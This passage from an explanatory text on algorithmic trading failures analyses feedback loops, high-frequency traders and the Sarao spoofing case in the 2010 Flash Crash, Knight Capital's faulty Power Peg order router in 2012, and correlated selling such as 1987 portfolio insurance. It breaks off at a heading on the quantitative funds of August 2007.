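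The pause may have brought the buyers back, but this is less certain. In a 2014 draft of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that short pauses help because they stop traders from rushing to sell ahead of one another and give everyone time to place new offers before the auction. The recovery began five seconds after trading resumed, which is consistent with their argument. But the price was then more than 6 percent lower than at 2:32, which may have been enough to attract bargain hunters without a pause, and a single event isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

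### How volume can feed on itself

The program's volume target may have created a feedback loop. Its sales raised the recorded volume, especially when fast traders resold the contracts several times, and the higher volume allowed the program to sell more in the next minute. Kyle, one of the economists in Kirilenko's team, made this point in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* and concluded that the surge in volume had sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

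A stylised model shows how strong the loop has to be. Suppose that trading unconnected with the program amounts to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells creates m contracts of recorded volume, including the sale itself and all later resales. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, total volume is B + mS. In the next minute it sells

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (B + mS) = 0.09B + 0.09mS

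The loop gain, which was 1.268 for the two booksellers, is therefore 0.09m. Sales rise towards a steady rate of 0.09B/(1 − 0.09m) if m is below 1/0.09, or about 11. If m is higher, the gain exceeds one and sales keep growing until the program has sold all its contracts or something stops the market.

With B set at 10,000 contracts a minute, a round figure for a busy day, the model gives these results.

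| Volume created per contract sold (m) | Loop gain | Steady sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,636 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9,000 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 1.08 | no steady rate | 11 minutes |

The feedback loop can do a lot of damage even if the rate of selling eventually levels off. At a gain of 0.90, for example, the sale takes about a fifth as long as it would if nobody resold the contracts.

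The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. To reproduce that figure in the model, m must be about 8 if other trading stays at 10,000 contracts a minute, or about 10 if it stays at 6,000, which is close to the average for the previous three days. The gain would then be roughly 0.7 or 0.9. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation attributes all the extra volume to the program, although many other investors were also selling. The loop therefore seems to have amplified the sale considerably, but the evidence gives no reason to think that it was explosive over the whole period.

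In the last seconds before the pause, m was probably far above 11 for a short time, because more than 27,000 contracts changed hands among traders who ended up with only about 200 more. At 9 percent of that volume, the program could have sold up to 2,400 additional contracts in the next minute, when the book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050. The exchange paused trading before the program could respond in full.

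### How the fall reached individual shares

The arbitrageurs spread the selling to the stock market. As they bought E-minis, some sold SPY, the largest exchange-traded fund tracking the S&P 500, and others sold individual shares in the index.

Many firms that normally made markets in shares had programs that paused automatically after an unusually large price move. Pausing is prudent for a single firm, because a sudden move may mean that a data feed is broken or that the firm has missed some news, and its staff need time to check. But on 6 May many firms paused at around the same time, and others offered to trade fewer shares or widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. Each withdrawal left the next seller with fewer offers, as when the dealer in the earlier example cancelled its offers to the fund.

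Small investors' *stop-loss orders* added to the selling. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell a share once its price falls to a stated level. It usually then becomes a market order, which has no minimum price, so an investor who wanted to sell at $35 could end up selling for far less.

In some shares, the best remaining offers were *stub quotes*, which are placeholder prices such as a penny to buy and $100,000 to sell. Market makers had to keep offers to buy and sell on the book at all times, and a firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty with stub quotes. Nobody expected trades at these prices, but once the ordinary offers had gone, an exchange would match a market order with a stub quote as with any other offer.

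Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. At one point Apple traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 stocks and funds at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from small investors.

The E-mini was already rising when Accenture's shares fell to one cent. The pause in Chicago had stopped trading only in the E-mini and had no direct effect on the stop-loss orders, withdrawn offers and placeholder quotes in the share market. By then, the disruption that the E-mini had started in shares could continue even if the E-mini fell no further.

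Splitting share trading among many exchanges seems to have made the worst prices more likely. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, measured how widely trading in each security was spread across venues and found that this helped explain the extreme price moves. The funds that traded at placeholder prices tended to be among those with more widely spread trading. This may be because each exchange has its own order book, so ordinary offers can run out on one while others still have some.

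### What the fast traders did

Public anger centred on the high-frequency traders. In a survey of financial advisers that June, more than 80 percent named excessive reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), the final version of the study by Kirilenko's team, is the best evidence on how these traders behaved, because it identifies the account on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May.

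More than 15,000 accounts traded the contract. Kirilenko and colleagues classified an account as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, it traded at least ten contracts on one of the days and kept its holdings small relative to its trading. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and during the day it could typically stray from that final position by no more than half a percent of volume. They called the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 190 on an average day, Market Makers. Because the labels were based on the days before the crash, the method did not force either group to behave the same way on 6 May.

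On all four days, the High Frequency Traders' combined position stayed within about 4,000 contracts and the Market Makers' within 1,500. Together, these intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the 75,000 for sale. During the fall, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. This was more than the intermediaries would hold, so most of this excess went to a third group, the Opportunistic Traders, who could hold more because many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

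To find out whether the fast traders changed their behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues related each group's trading to price movements, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + β₀Δp(t) + β₁Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀Δp(t−20) + error

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, Δy is the change in that number over one second, and Δp is the change in price, in steps of a quarter of an index point. A negative δ means the group tends to get rid of whatever it holds. The β terms show whether it buys or sells when the price rises, immediately and up to 20 seconds later.

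High Frequency Traders and Market Makers traded differently even on ordinary days. According to the 2014 draft, when the price rose by one step, High Frequency Traders bought about 32 extra contracts in the same second and Market Makers sold about 14 extra. Market Makers traded against price movements, as textbook dealers do, while High Frequency Traders bought as prices rose and sold as they fell, then reversed their trades some 10 to 20 seconds later.

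The team then let every coefficient take a different value during the crash. For the High Frequency Traders, only one of the price coefficients changed significantly while prices were falling, and a joint test showed no significant change overall. The Market Makers' pattern did change. These results led to the study's best-known conclusion, that the High Frequency Traders kept trading as they had on the previous three days.

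The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it may seem. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, compared with almost 73,000 seconds of trading on the three earlier days, so the test could have missed a moderate change. The data also include only completed trades, so they do not show offers that firms cancelled. The study therefore shows fairly well that the fast traders did not start selling in a new way, but it cannot show who removed 99 percent of the offers to buy.

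High Frequency Traders could make the fall worse without changing their behaviour. Before a typical fall in the best buying price, they did about 55 percent of the aggressive selling in the last 100 contracts at the old price, compared with 34 percent in general. Their share dropped to 15 percent at the new price. They were selling to the last buyers at the old price just before slower traders could. In a calm market this brings forward a small price change by a fraction of a second, but when buy orders are running out, it speeds up the decline.

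The team's emphasis shifted between versions of the paper. They wrote in 2011 that the fast traders' responses exacerbated volatility, in 2014 that the traders contributed to the crash without causing it, and in 2017 mainly that the way they traded did not change. These statements are compatible, because firms that hold so little could not have absorbed the sale, and they added to the selling pressure when they sold what they had bought.

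On this evidence, the crash was an interaction failure. The selling program followed its volume target, the fast traders kept their holdings small, other firms' programs paused as intended, and the exchanges matched the orders they received. The seller's decision to ignore price and time was a poor one that afternoon, but the program carried it out correctly, and the harm depended on how other systems responded. The 2014 draft drew the lesson that "unrelated trading algorithms" can cascade into an event that affects the whole financial system.

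### Doubts about the selling program

Nanex, a market data firm, disputed this account from the start. Its founder, Eric Hunsader, told Euromoney (*Securities trading*) that the mutual fund's algorithm was a red herring. In *Flash Crash Mystery Solved* (2013), the firm reported matching all 6,438 of the program's trades to the market record and argued that the program never sent an order that would trade immediately. In a statement carried by Financial Planning (*Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*), it said the trades did not occur near the point where the crash started.

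A program that only places limit orders above the highest price buyers are offering does not use up offers to buy. It can still absorb demand that would otherwise support the price, but other traders have to push the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the seller's own trading records and found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which contradicts the claim that the program only waited for buyers.

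Some smaller details of the official account are also open to question. ai-CIO's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* reports that the algorithm belonged to Waddell & Reed's broker, Barclays Capital. In The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May*, Hunsader disputes the regulators' statement that the algorithm had no price limit, and another ai-CIO article mentions a minimum price. If there was a minimum, it was too low to prevent the sale of 35,000 contracts during the fall.

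The seller's records partly support Nanex on timing. A working paper based on those records, quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, concludes that the seller's trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the pause, but that other traders sold heavily about 300 milliseconds after those trades, at the same moment the price dropped sharply. That delay is long enough for a program to detect a trade and react. The timing makes it hard to treat the sale as irrelevant, but it does not prove that the others were reacting to the seller, since both might have been responding to something else.

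If other traders' reactions caused the damage, the seller's program did less of it directly, and more came from the interaction between them. Nanex's alternative also involves interaction, with the fast traders' programs as the main participants. Nanex also accused some traders of *quote stuffing*, or sending floods of orders to slow down competitors. Those programs too would have done what their owners wanted, but the owners would have intended some of the harm, unlike the booksellers or, as far as anyone knows, Waddell & Reed.

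### Why the buyers disappeared

A large sale can explain the pressure on prices, but not fully why so few buyers remained by 2:45. One possible explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down, as Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. The seller then had to rely on whoever was trading in Chicago, which made the sale extremely expensive.

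According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, prices for the same stocks had already diverged across venues just before the crash, and the stocks where arbitrage first broke down were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The joint report instead said that arbitrage kept E-mini and SPY prices together as both fell.

The trading records suggest that the arbitrage links weakened late in the decline, since Opportunistic Traders, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the surplus contracts. If arbitrage had failed completely at 2:32, the intermediaries would have reached their limits almost immediately. It may well have failed in the final minutes, when prices were moving too fast for traders to be confident of completing both halves of a trade.

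This would still be an interaction failure, but of a less familiar kind. The booksellers' prices escalated because both programs kept reacting, whereas here the trouble would have started when some arbitrageurs withdrew, which is a sensible response to unreliable prices.

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) offered another reason for the shortage of buyers. They call a flow of orders *toxic* when market makers are likely to lose money by trading with it, typically because the people placing the orders know more than they do. A market maker who keeps buying just before prices fall will eventually stop. Easley and colleagues measured toxicity with an index called VPIN. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and takes, for each block, the difference between buying and selling as a share of the total:

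VPIN = average of |buying volume − selling volume| ÷ block volume

A block of 10,000 contracts with 7,000 initiated by sellers and 3,000 by buyers scores 0.4. The index is the average score over recent blocks, and a high value means orders are arriving mostly from one side. Easley and colleagues found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash, so in their view market makers had good reason to leave before the large sale began.

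Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko (2014) tested VPIN on E-mini data in which they could identify almost perfectly whether the buyer or the seller had started each trade. They found that VPIN predicted short-run volatility poorly and reached its record high after the crash. Most of its apparent predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading volume. These findings seriously weaken the case for using VPIN as a warning signal. The underlying idea may still be right, since market makers can become wary of one-sided orders even if VPIN measures those orders badly.

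If toxicity drove the market makers out, the crash was still an interaction failure, because each firm would have been responding to other firms' orders. It would be closer to a common-cause failure if many firms had used the same warning signal and threshold and left together. The trading records cannot settle this because they do not include the firms' rules.

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for the recovery in the timing of trade reports. Around the start of the crash, reports of SPY trades began to reach the public data feed later and later, so traders who relied on it were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, late trades began to be labeled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The label may therefore have helped bring buyers back, instead of the exchange's pause or in addition to it.

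The late reports could equally have been a symptom of the crash, if some firms could not report trades fast enough during the rush. Aldrich and colleagues called their observations on this point preliminary and tenuous. If the late reports did drive traders away, the crash would have included a component failure, because a reporting system that falls 90 seconds behind has malfunctioned. Other programs would still have had to react for that fault to become a collapse.

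### The case against Navinder Sarao

Almost five years after the crash, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, of contributing to it. Prosecutors and the CFTC said that he had repeatedly placed large orders to sell E-minis at prices above the market without intending them to be filled, a practice called *spoofing*. Many trading programs use the order book to predict prices, so large sell orders can lead them to predict a fall and lower their own prices. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea did not settle whether his orders had caused the crash.

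Aldrich and colleagues examined whether Sarao's orders caused the crash, using a record of the E-mini order book that was accurate to a thousandth of a second and covered the ten best prices on each side. In the hour before the crash, offers to sell increasingly outweighed offers to buy, but only at prices some distance from the latest trade. That pattern is consistent with what the government said Sarao was doing. They then measured how such imbalances had affected later prices on a sample of days, and found either no effect or a tiny one. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data were consistent with the joint report's explanation of a large, badly executed sale in a nervous market.

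Experts working for the government had found significant price effects from similar imbalances, so the statistical evidence was in dispute. An average over several days may also understate the effect of the same orders when the order book was nearly empty. Since nobody outside the trading firms can see their code, Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some programs were monitoring distant imbalances and left the market because of them. Still, the government's theory requires a relatively small trader's orders to have had a very large effect, and the best available measurements show almost none.

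Even if the government was right about Sarao, the crash would not have required any program to malfunction. His orders would have given other traders' programs false information about the market, and those programs would have responded to it as their owners intended. The crash would still meet the definition of an interaction failure, although one participant had set out to deceive the others. Sarao stood to profit from small price movements, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else in the market could have foreseen a collapse on this scale.

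## How one faulty order router cost Knight Capital $460 million

Two years after the Flash Crash, a malfunctioning program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a broker and market maker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, the firm's computers traded shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted. The final loss was $461.1 million, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012).

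The fullest public account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). It settled charges that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, Knight's *order router*, a program that takes orders from the rest of a broker's system and sends them to exchanges. For each customer order, called the parent order, SMARS sent out one or more smaller child orders, depending on how many shares were available. It was a narrow algorithm because it only filled orders that other people had placed.

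### Leftover code and a reused flag

Knight's order router, SMARS, had a function called Power Peg. Originally, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where SMARS could still run it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it, but did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change caused no problems for seven years because the old code was never activated in that time.

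In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start a program on 1 August that would let market makers offer small investors slightly better prices. To take part, Knight wrote new code for SMARS. To switch this code on, the programmers reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had previously switched on Power Peg. Reusing a flag is safe if the old code is gone, and Knight intended to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code.

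SMARS ran on eight servers, and Knight installed the new code on them in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one server, which still had Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

### One order on two servers

Suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares, and SMARS sends child orders for 100 shares each. The result depends on which server receives the order.

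| Step | On an updated server | On the eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives with the flag set to "yes" | The flag starts the new code | The flag starts Power Peg |
| The first three child orders trade | The customer has 300 shares | The customer has 300 shares |
| The router should now stop | It stops, because the order is full | Power Peg no longer has a working counter, so it continues |
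| A fourth child order | None | It buys 100 shares for Knight itself, and more child orders follow |

Another part of Knight's system did register that the customer's order was full, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders that morning into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. On average, each customer order produced almost 19,000 trades of about 100 shares, or roughly seven trades a second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, the order in the example would have been filled in less than half a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would need to buy back.

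Power Peg did not react to the trades it had already made. Feedback from completed trades normally makes an order router stop, but Knight had accidentally removed it in 2005. The fly book's price had almost the opposite cause, since the two booksellers' programs reacted too strongly to each other.

### Warnings, limits and a failed repair

The times below come from the SEC's order, the rules on trading pauses and press reports.

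| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sends the first of 97 error e-mails |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the unwanted trading begins |
| about 9:35 | NYSE officials call Knight |
| 9:45 | Automatic pauses in single stocks become available |
| 9:58 | Trading volume on the NYSE peaks |
| about 10:15 | Volume is close to normal again |

The e-mails concerned a separate batch of orders, for trading before the market opened. They referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. The problem is easier to see in hindsight, and someone skimming the messages might have found the word "disabled" reassuring. But 97 messages about a function Knight had abandoned in 2003 would have given an engineer good reason to check the servers, and Knight had almost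 90 minutes to do so before the market opened.

Knight had several controls against erroneous orders, but most of them checked orders before they reached SMARS, and these errors began inside it. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have revealed the fault almost immediately. Another control kept an order's price limit within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The SEC found that the 212 orders were exempt for this reason.

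The unwanted shares went into an internal account used partly for trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit. Knight's total position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a pace at which the account would have passed its limit in under a second. Trading was slower at first, but the account must still have passed the limit quickly.

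Passing the limit did not stop the orders, because Knight had not linked the account to any control that could block them. The firm relied on people watching a monitoring tool that did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed positions from several sources. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down when they exceeded a profit-and-loss limit.

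Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Returning to the previous version is a standard and usually sensible response when trouble follows an update, because the previous version worked. But the incoming orders still carried the flag that started Power Peg in the previous version, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

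*Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared trading volume on the NYSE that morning with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent higher in the first minute and 116 percent higher by the third. The increase peaked at 9:58, when volume was about six times the average. A repair that made things worse could explain some of the later growth, but the SEC does not say when the repair was made.

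A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) says that NYSE officials called Knight at about 9:35, while its traders and supervisors were struggling to work out which system was at fault. The exchange called several more times before deciding to shut the firm off.

Other traders were baffled that Knight took so long to stop trading, since most similar firms could do so with a single command. Bernard Donefer, a professor interviewed in Cendrowski's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012), pointed out that market makers must stay in the market, while other fast traders can stop for a while. That obligation could explain a delay of a few minutes, but hardly one of 45 minutes.

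Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident that exposed the same weakness. In October 2011, it tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using the test data to produce automated quotes. Knight changed how that system operated and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

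### How the market responded

By the definitions used for the earlier cases, Knight's loss began as a component failure. SMARS was supposed to stop sending orders once the original order was filled, but it did not. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that Knight's rivals do not seem to have had similar problems, although the new NYSE program started for everyone on the same day. The exchanges matched each order as designed. Power Peg kept sending orders regardless of how many had traded, so the fault could continue without any particular reaction from other firms' programs.

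The effects still reached well beyond Knight. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. The fault gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. Rexrode (2012) reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* that Harley-Davidson shares fell 12 percent, while shares of Wizzard Software, a small company, rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

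Other firms' programs detected the errors and began trading against Knight, according to The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012). If so, they probably limited the price moves by selling the shares that Knight was driving up and buying those it was driving down. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, many programs had stopped trading or added to the selling. All 4 million of Knight's trades had a counterparty, but The Japan Times does not cite trading records, so it is hard to say how common this response was.

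*Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) found that stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved by about 4 percent, up where it was buying and down where it was selling. They also became much less liquid. Prices, and the gaps between buying and selling prices, took a day to return to normal.

The market as a whole barely moved. Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* (2012) reports that the S&P 500 slipped 0.3 percent that day. One likely reason is that Knight's positions nearly cancelled out, because it owned only about $350 million more in shares than it owed. Its positions were larger in total than the sale of futures in the Flash Crash, but they were spread over 154 stocks and went in both directions, so arbitrage programs had little overall movement to pass on.

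The exchanges had two safeguards, both introduced after the Flash Crash. The first, which the SEC (2010) approved in stages, paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. According to the SEC's guide for investors, *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, these pauses operated only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m., to avoid disrupting the market's opening and closing. They were therefore unavailable for the first third of the episode.

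Arab News reported five paused stocks, while Financial Advisor's *Knight market making unit had technical issue in early swings* reported at least six and added that exchange staff stepped in to steady individual stocks. Both numbers are well below the 37 stocks that moved by more than 10 percent, many of which presumably moved too early or too gradually to trigger a pause. When one stock was paused, SMARS could still trade the other 153.

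The second safeguard was a set of rules for cancelling trades at clearly mistaken prices. The NYSE reviewed 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, The TRADE reported the next day. Where the pauses did not apply, exchanges could cancel trades at least 10 percent away from the last normal price if an event involved five to 20 stocks, or at least 30 percent away if it involved more than 20. Because Knight's error affected so many stocks, a trade at a price 15 percent too high had to stand, although the exchange could have cancelled it if the error had affected only ten.

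Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended this outcome. She saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Firms that had traded with Knight in good faith could keep their gains, and Knight had to get rid of its positions. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount. The final loss was about 7 percent of the positions' total value.

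Schapiro also said that the safeguards adopted after the Flash Crash had helped to limit the impact (quoted in the law firm CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue*, 2012). They probably did for the few stocks that the exchanges paused, and the cancellation rules gave other traders some certainty. But neither safeguard stopped the faulty orders, so the damage kept growing until SMARS stopped sending them.

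Some effects lasted longer than the price swings. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that large investors paid more to trade for over a week. An earlier version of their study, *The Rogue Algorithm and Its Discontents* (Sağlam, Bogousslavsky and Collin-Dufresne, 2015), reported that liquidity also fell in stocks for which Knight was a market maker but which it had barely traded during the episode. This suggests that both Knight's mistaken orders and the loss of its ordinary ones harmed the market. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) found that gaps between buying and selling prices also widened by up to a third for options on the affected stocks.

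Customers' reactions soon put Knight in danger. Vanguard and E-Trade temporarily stopped sending it orders, and its shares lost 75 percent of their value in two days. Each customer had good reason to avoid a firm that might fail, but losing many of them at once made failure more likely. In its notice of a $400 million rescue by outside investors, Knight Capital Group (2012) said that the trading loss had led to a loss of confidence and a liquidity crisis that could have put it out of business. This second stage resembles an interaction failure, although people rather than programs decided to leave.

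### An interaction failure inside the firm

Inside Knight, the fault lay in how several parts worked together, and each part depended on another to keep count of the shares. This was a component failure only if all of Knight is treated as one component, which is how it looked to the exchanges because they received orders from a single firm.

Power Peg depended on a counter that Knight had moved. The part of the system that registered when an order had been filled could not stop SMARS. The controls on incoming orders were enough only if SMARS never sent out more shares than a customer had ordered. The account that collected the surplus shares recorded them correctly, but only a person watching a screen could act on the record.

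The flag created a similar mismatch. The systems that set it used "yes" to mark an order as eligible for the new NYSE program, but the eighth server still treated "yes" as a signal for Power Peg. Each meaning had been correct at some time, and the error arose because both were in use at once.

The accident also depended on an unlucky combination of decisions. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the eighth server would have had no harmful code to run. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have filled the 212 orders in an outdated way and stopped. A new flag would not have activated the old code, and a complete installation would have removed it. Leaving old code in place, moving a function and reusing a flag are all routine in software maintenance, and they caused no visible harm until a technician missed a server.

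The case still differs from the Flash Crash and the fly book. One part, Power Peg, had been defective since 2005. Knight also owned all the parts and could have inspected and tested them together, whereas Waddell & Reed, the fund company behind the large sale in the Flash Crash, had no such access to the fast traders' programs.

Commenting on Knight two days after the accident, Ed Schlesinger, an engineering professor also interviewed by Cendrowski, said that a firm can carefully review its own code but cannot judge how that code will interact with thousands of other algorithms until it is in use. Knight's fault, however, was the kind that a review can find. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter.

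Some experts also blamed the exchanges for changing their rules too often, which forced trading firms to keep updating their software. By early August the NYSE had made 35 changes that year and Nasdaq had made 93. The SEC had approved the new program only in early July. The NYSE replied that the program's details had been public since October and that several firms, including Knight, had tested the system successfully. Frequent changes create more opportunities for a mistake like Knight's. But Knight could not have learned from a successful test of the new code that one server would later be left without it.

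## Similar systems that act at the same moment

When Knight's router malfunctioned, other firms' programs seem to have limited the damage by taking the opposite side of its trades. A market loses that protection in a common-cause failure, when most of its programs try to make the same trade because they share a rule, a signal or a model.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a one-sentence false report of explosions at the White House. *Syrian hackers claim AP hack that tipped stock market by $136 billion* (Fisher, 2013, Washington Post) describes the brief fall in share prices that followed. Many of the sellers would presumably have reacted to this shared signal even if they could not see anyone else's trades, so the fall was closer to a common-cause failure than to an interaction failure.

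### How small correlations add up

Suppose n programs trade the same share. In any minute, each program's order is the number of shares it buys, with sales counted as negative. The orders average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between any two programs' orders is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The spread of the total is then

variance of total orders = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

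The nσ² term is the sum of the programs' individual variances. The rest comes from pairs of programs, with each program adding ρσ² for each of its n − 1 partners. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of programs, so even a weak correlation eventually accounts for most of the total variance.

If 100 programs place independent orders, each with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of the orders has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the correlation between each pair of orders is 0.3, the variance of the sum is 100 × (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 3,070 and its standard deviation is about 55.

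| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the total, 100 programs | Standard deviation of the total, 10,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 1,005 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 3,164 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 5,478 |

A correlation of 0.01 between programs would be very hard to detect by comparing two of them, but among 10,000 programs it makes the standard deviation of their total about ten times what it would be if they were independent.

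If a shared signal accounts for 30 percent of the variance in each program's orders, the orders of any two programs have a correlation of 0.3. With 100 programs, the signal accounts for about 98 percent of the variance in their total orders, because the variations specific to each program mostly cancel out.

Suppose other traders will buy at most 30 units a minute from these 100 programs, and the programs' combined orders follow a bell curve. Independent programs would try to sell more than that in about one minute out of 740, compared with about 29 minutes out of 100 if their orders had a correlation of 0.3. Each program's orders are equally variable in both cases, so testing one program alone would not reveal the difference.

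The formula's main weakness is that it treats ρ as fixed. Programs with the same emergency rule can look unrelated for years and then all sell on the day the rule applies.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The 1988 Brady report, from a presidential task force chaired by Nicholas Brady, gave much of the blame to *portfolio insurance*, a method that pension funds and other large investors used to keep their holdings above a minimum value. A computer model calculated how much of a fund to hold in shares and lowered that amount as prices fell.

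A simple version of the rule holds shares worth three times the fund's cushion, the amount by which its total value exceeds the minimum. Take a fund with $60 million in shares, $40 million in cash and a minimum of $80 million. Its cushion is $20 million. If share prices fall 10 percent, the shares are worth $54 million and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund sells $12 million. In general,

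required sale = (multiple − 1) × value of shares held × fractional fall in price

The rule protects a single fund well as long as somebody else will buy. But the Brady report estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Prices had fallen about 10 percent in the three days before the weekend, after bad news about the US trade deficit and a proposed tax change. The report calculated that the models required sales of at least $12 billion by that weekend, but that the insurers had sold less than $4 billion.

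On Monday the insurers tried to catch up by selling futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40 percent of that day's futures trading excluding the exchange's own floor traders. Three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. Some other institutions understood the rule and sold early, expecting the insurers to push prices lower. As in 2010, arbitrage carried the selling from futures to shares.

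The episode combined a common-cause failure with a feedback loop. The initial sales were a common-cause failure because the first 10 percent fall would have required the insurers to sell about $12 billion even if their sales had not affected prices. But their sales did affect prices, and each further fall of 1 percent required them to sell roughly another $1.2 billion from $60 billion of shares. The loop gain was therefore the number of percentage points by which $1.2 billion of sales lowered the market.

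*An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility of Program Trading and Dynamic Hedging Strategies* (Grossman, 1988) offers an explanation for why so few people prepared for the selling. Investors could have insured themselves by buying put options, contracts that give the right to sell at a stated price. Heavy demand would have made the options expensive, and everyone could have seen from the price how many investors planned to sell if the market fell. A rule stored in a computer has no market price, so each fund could assume that its own plan was unusual.

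Portfolio insurance cannot explain the whole crash. *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) found that 19 of 23 national markets fell more than 20 percent that month, including many where computerised trading was rare. Judging by the Brady figures, the insurers' rule probably still worsened the fall in the United States, because they sold so much in one day regardless of price.

Some modern funds follow the same arithmetic. A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises investors a multiple of an index's daily return. A fund that promises twice the return and has $100 million of investors' money holds $200 million of exposure to the index. If the index falls 5 percent, the fund loses $10 million, which leaves it with $90 million of investors' money and $190 million of exposure. It now needs only $180 million of exposure, so it must sell $10 million, exactly what the formula for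 portfolio insurance gives with a multiple of two. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent trading in South Korea as evidence that such funds can amplify falls in share prices. Unlike the insurers' plans, these sales are fairly easy to predict, because the funds publish their targets.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

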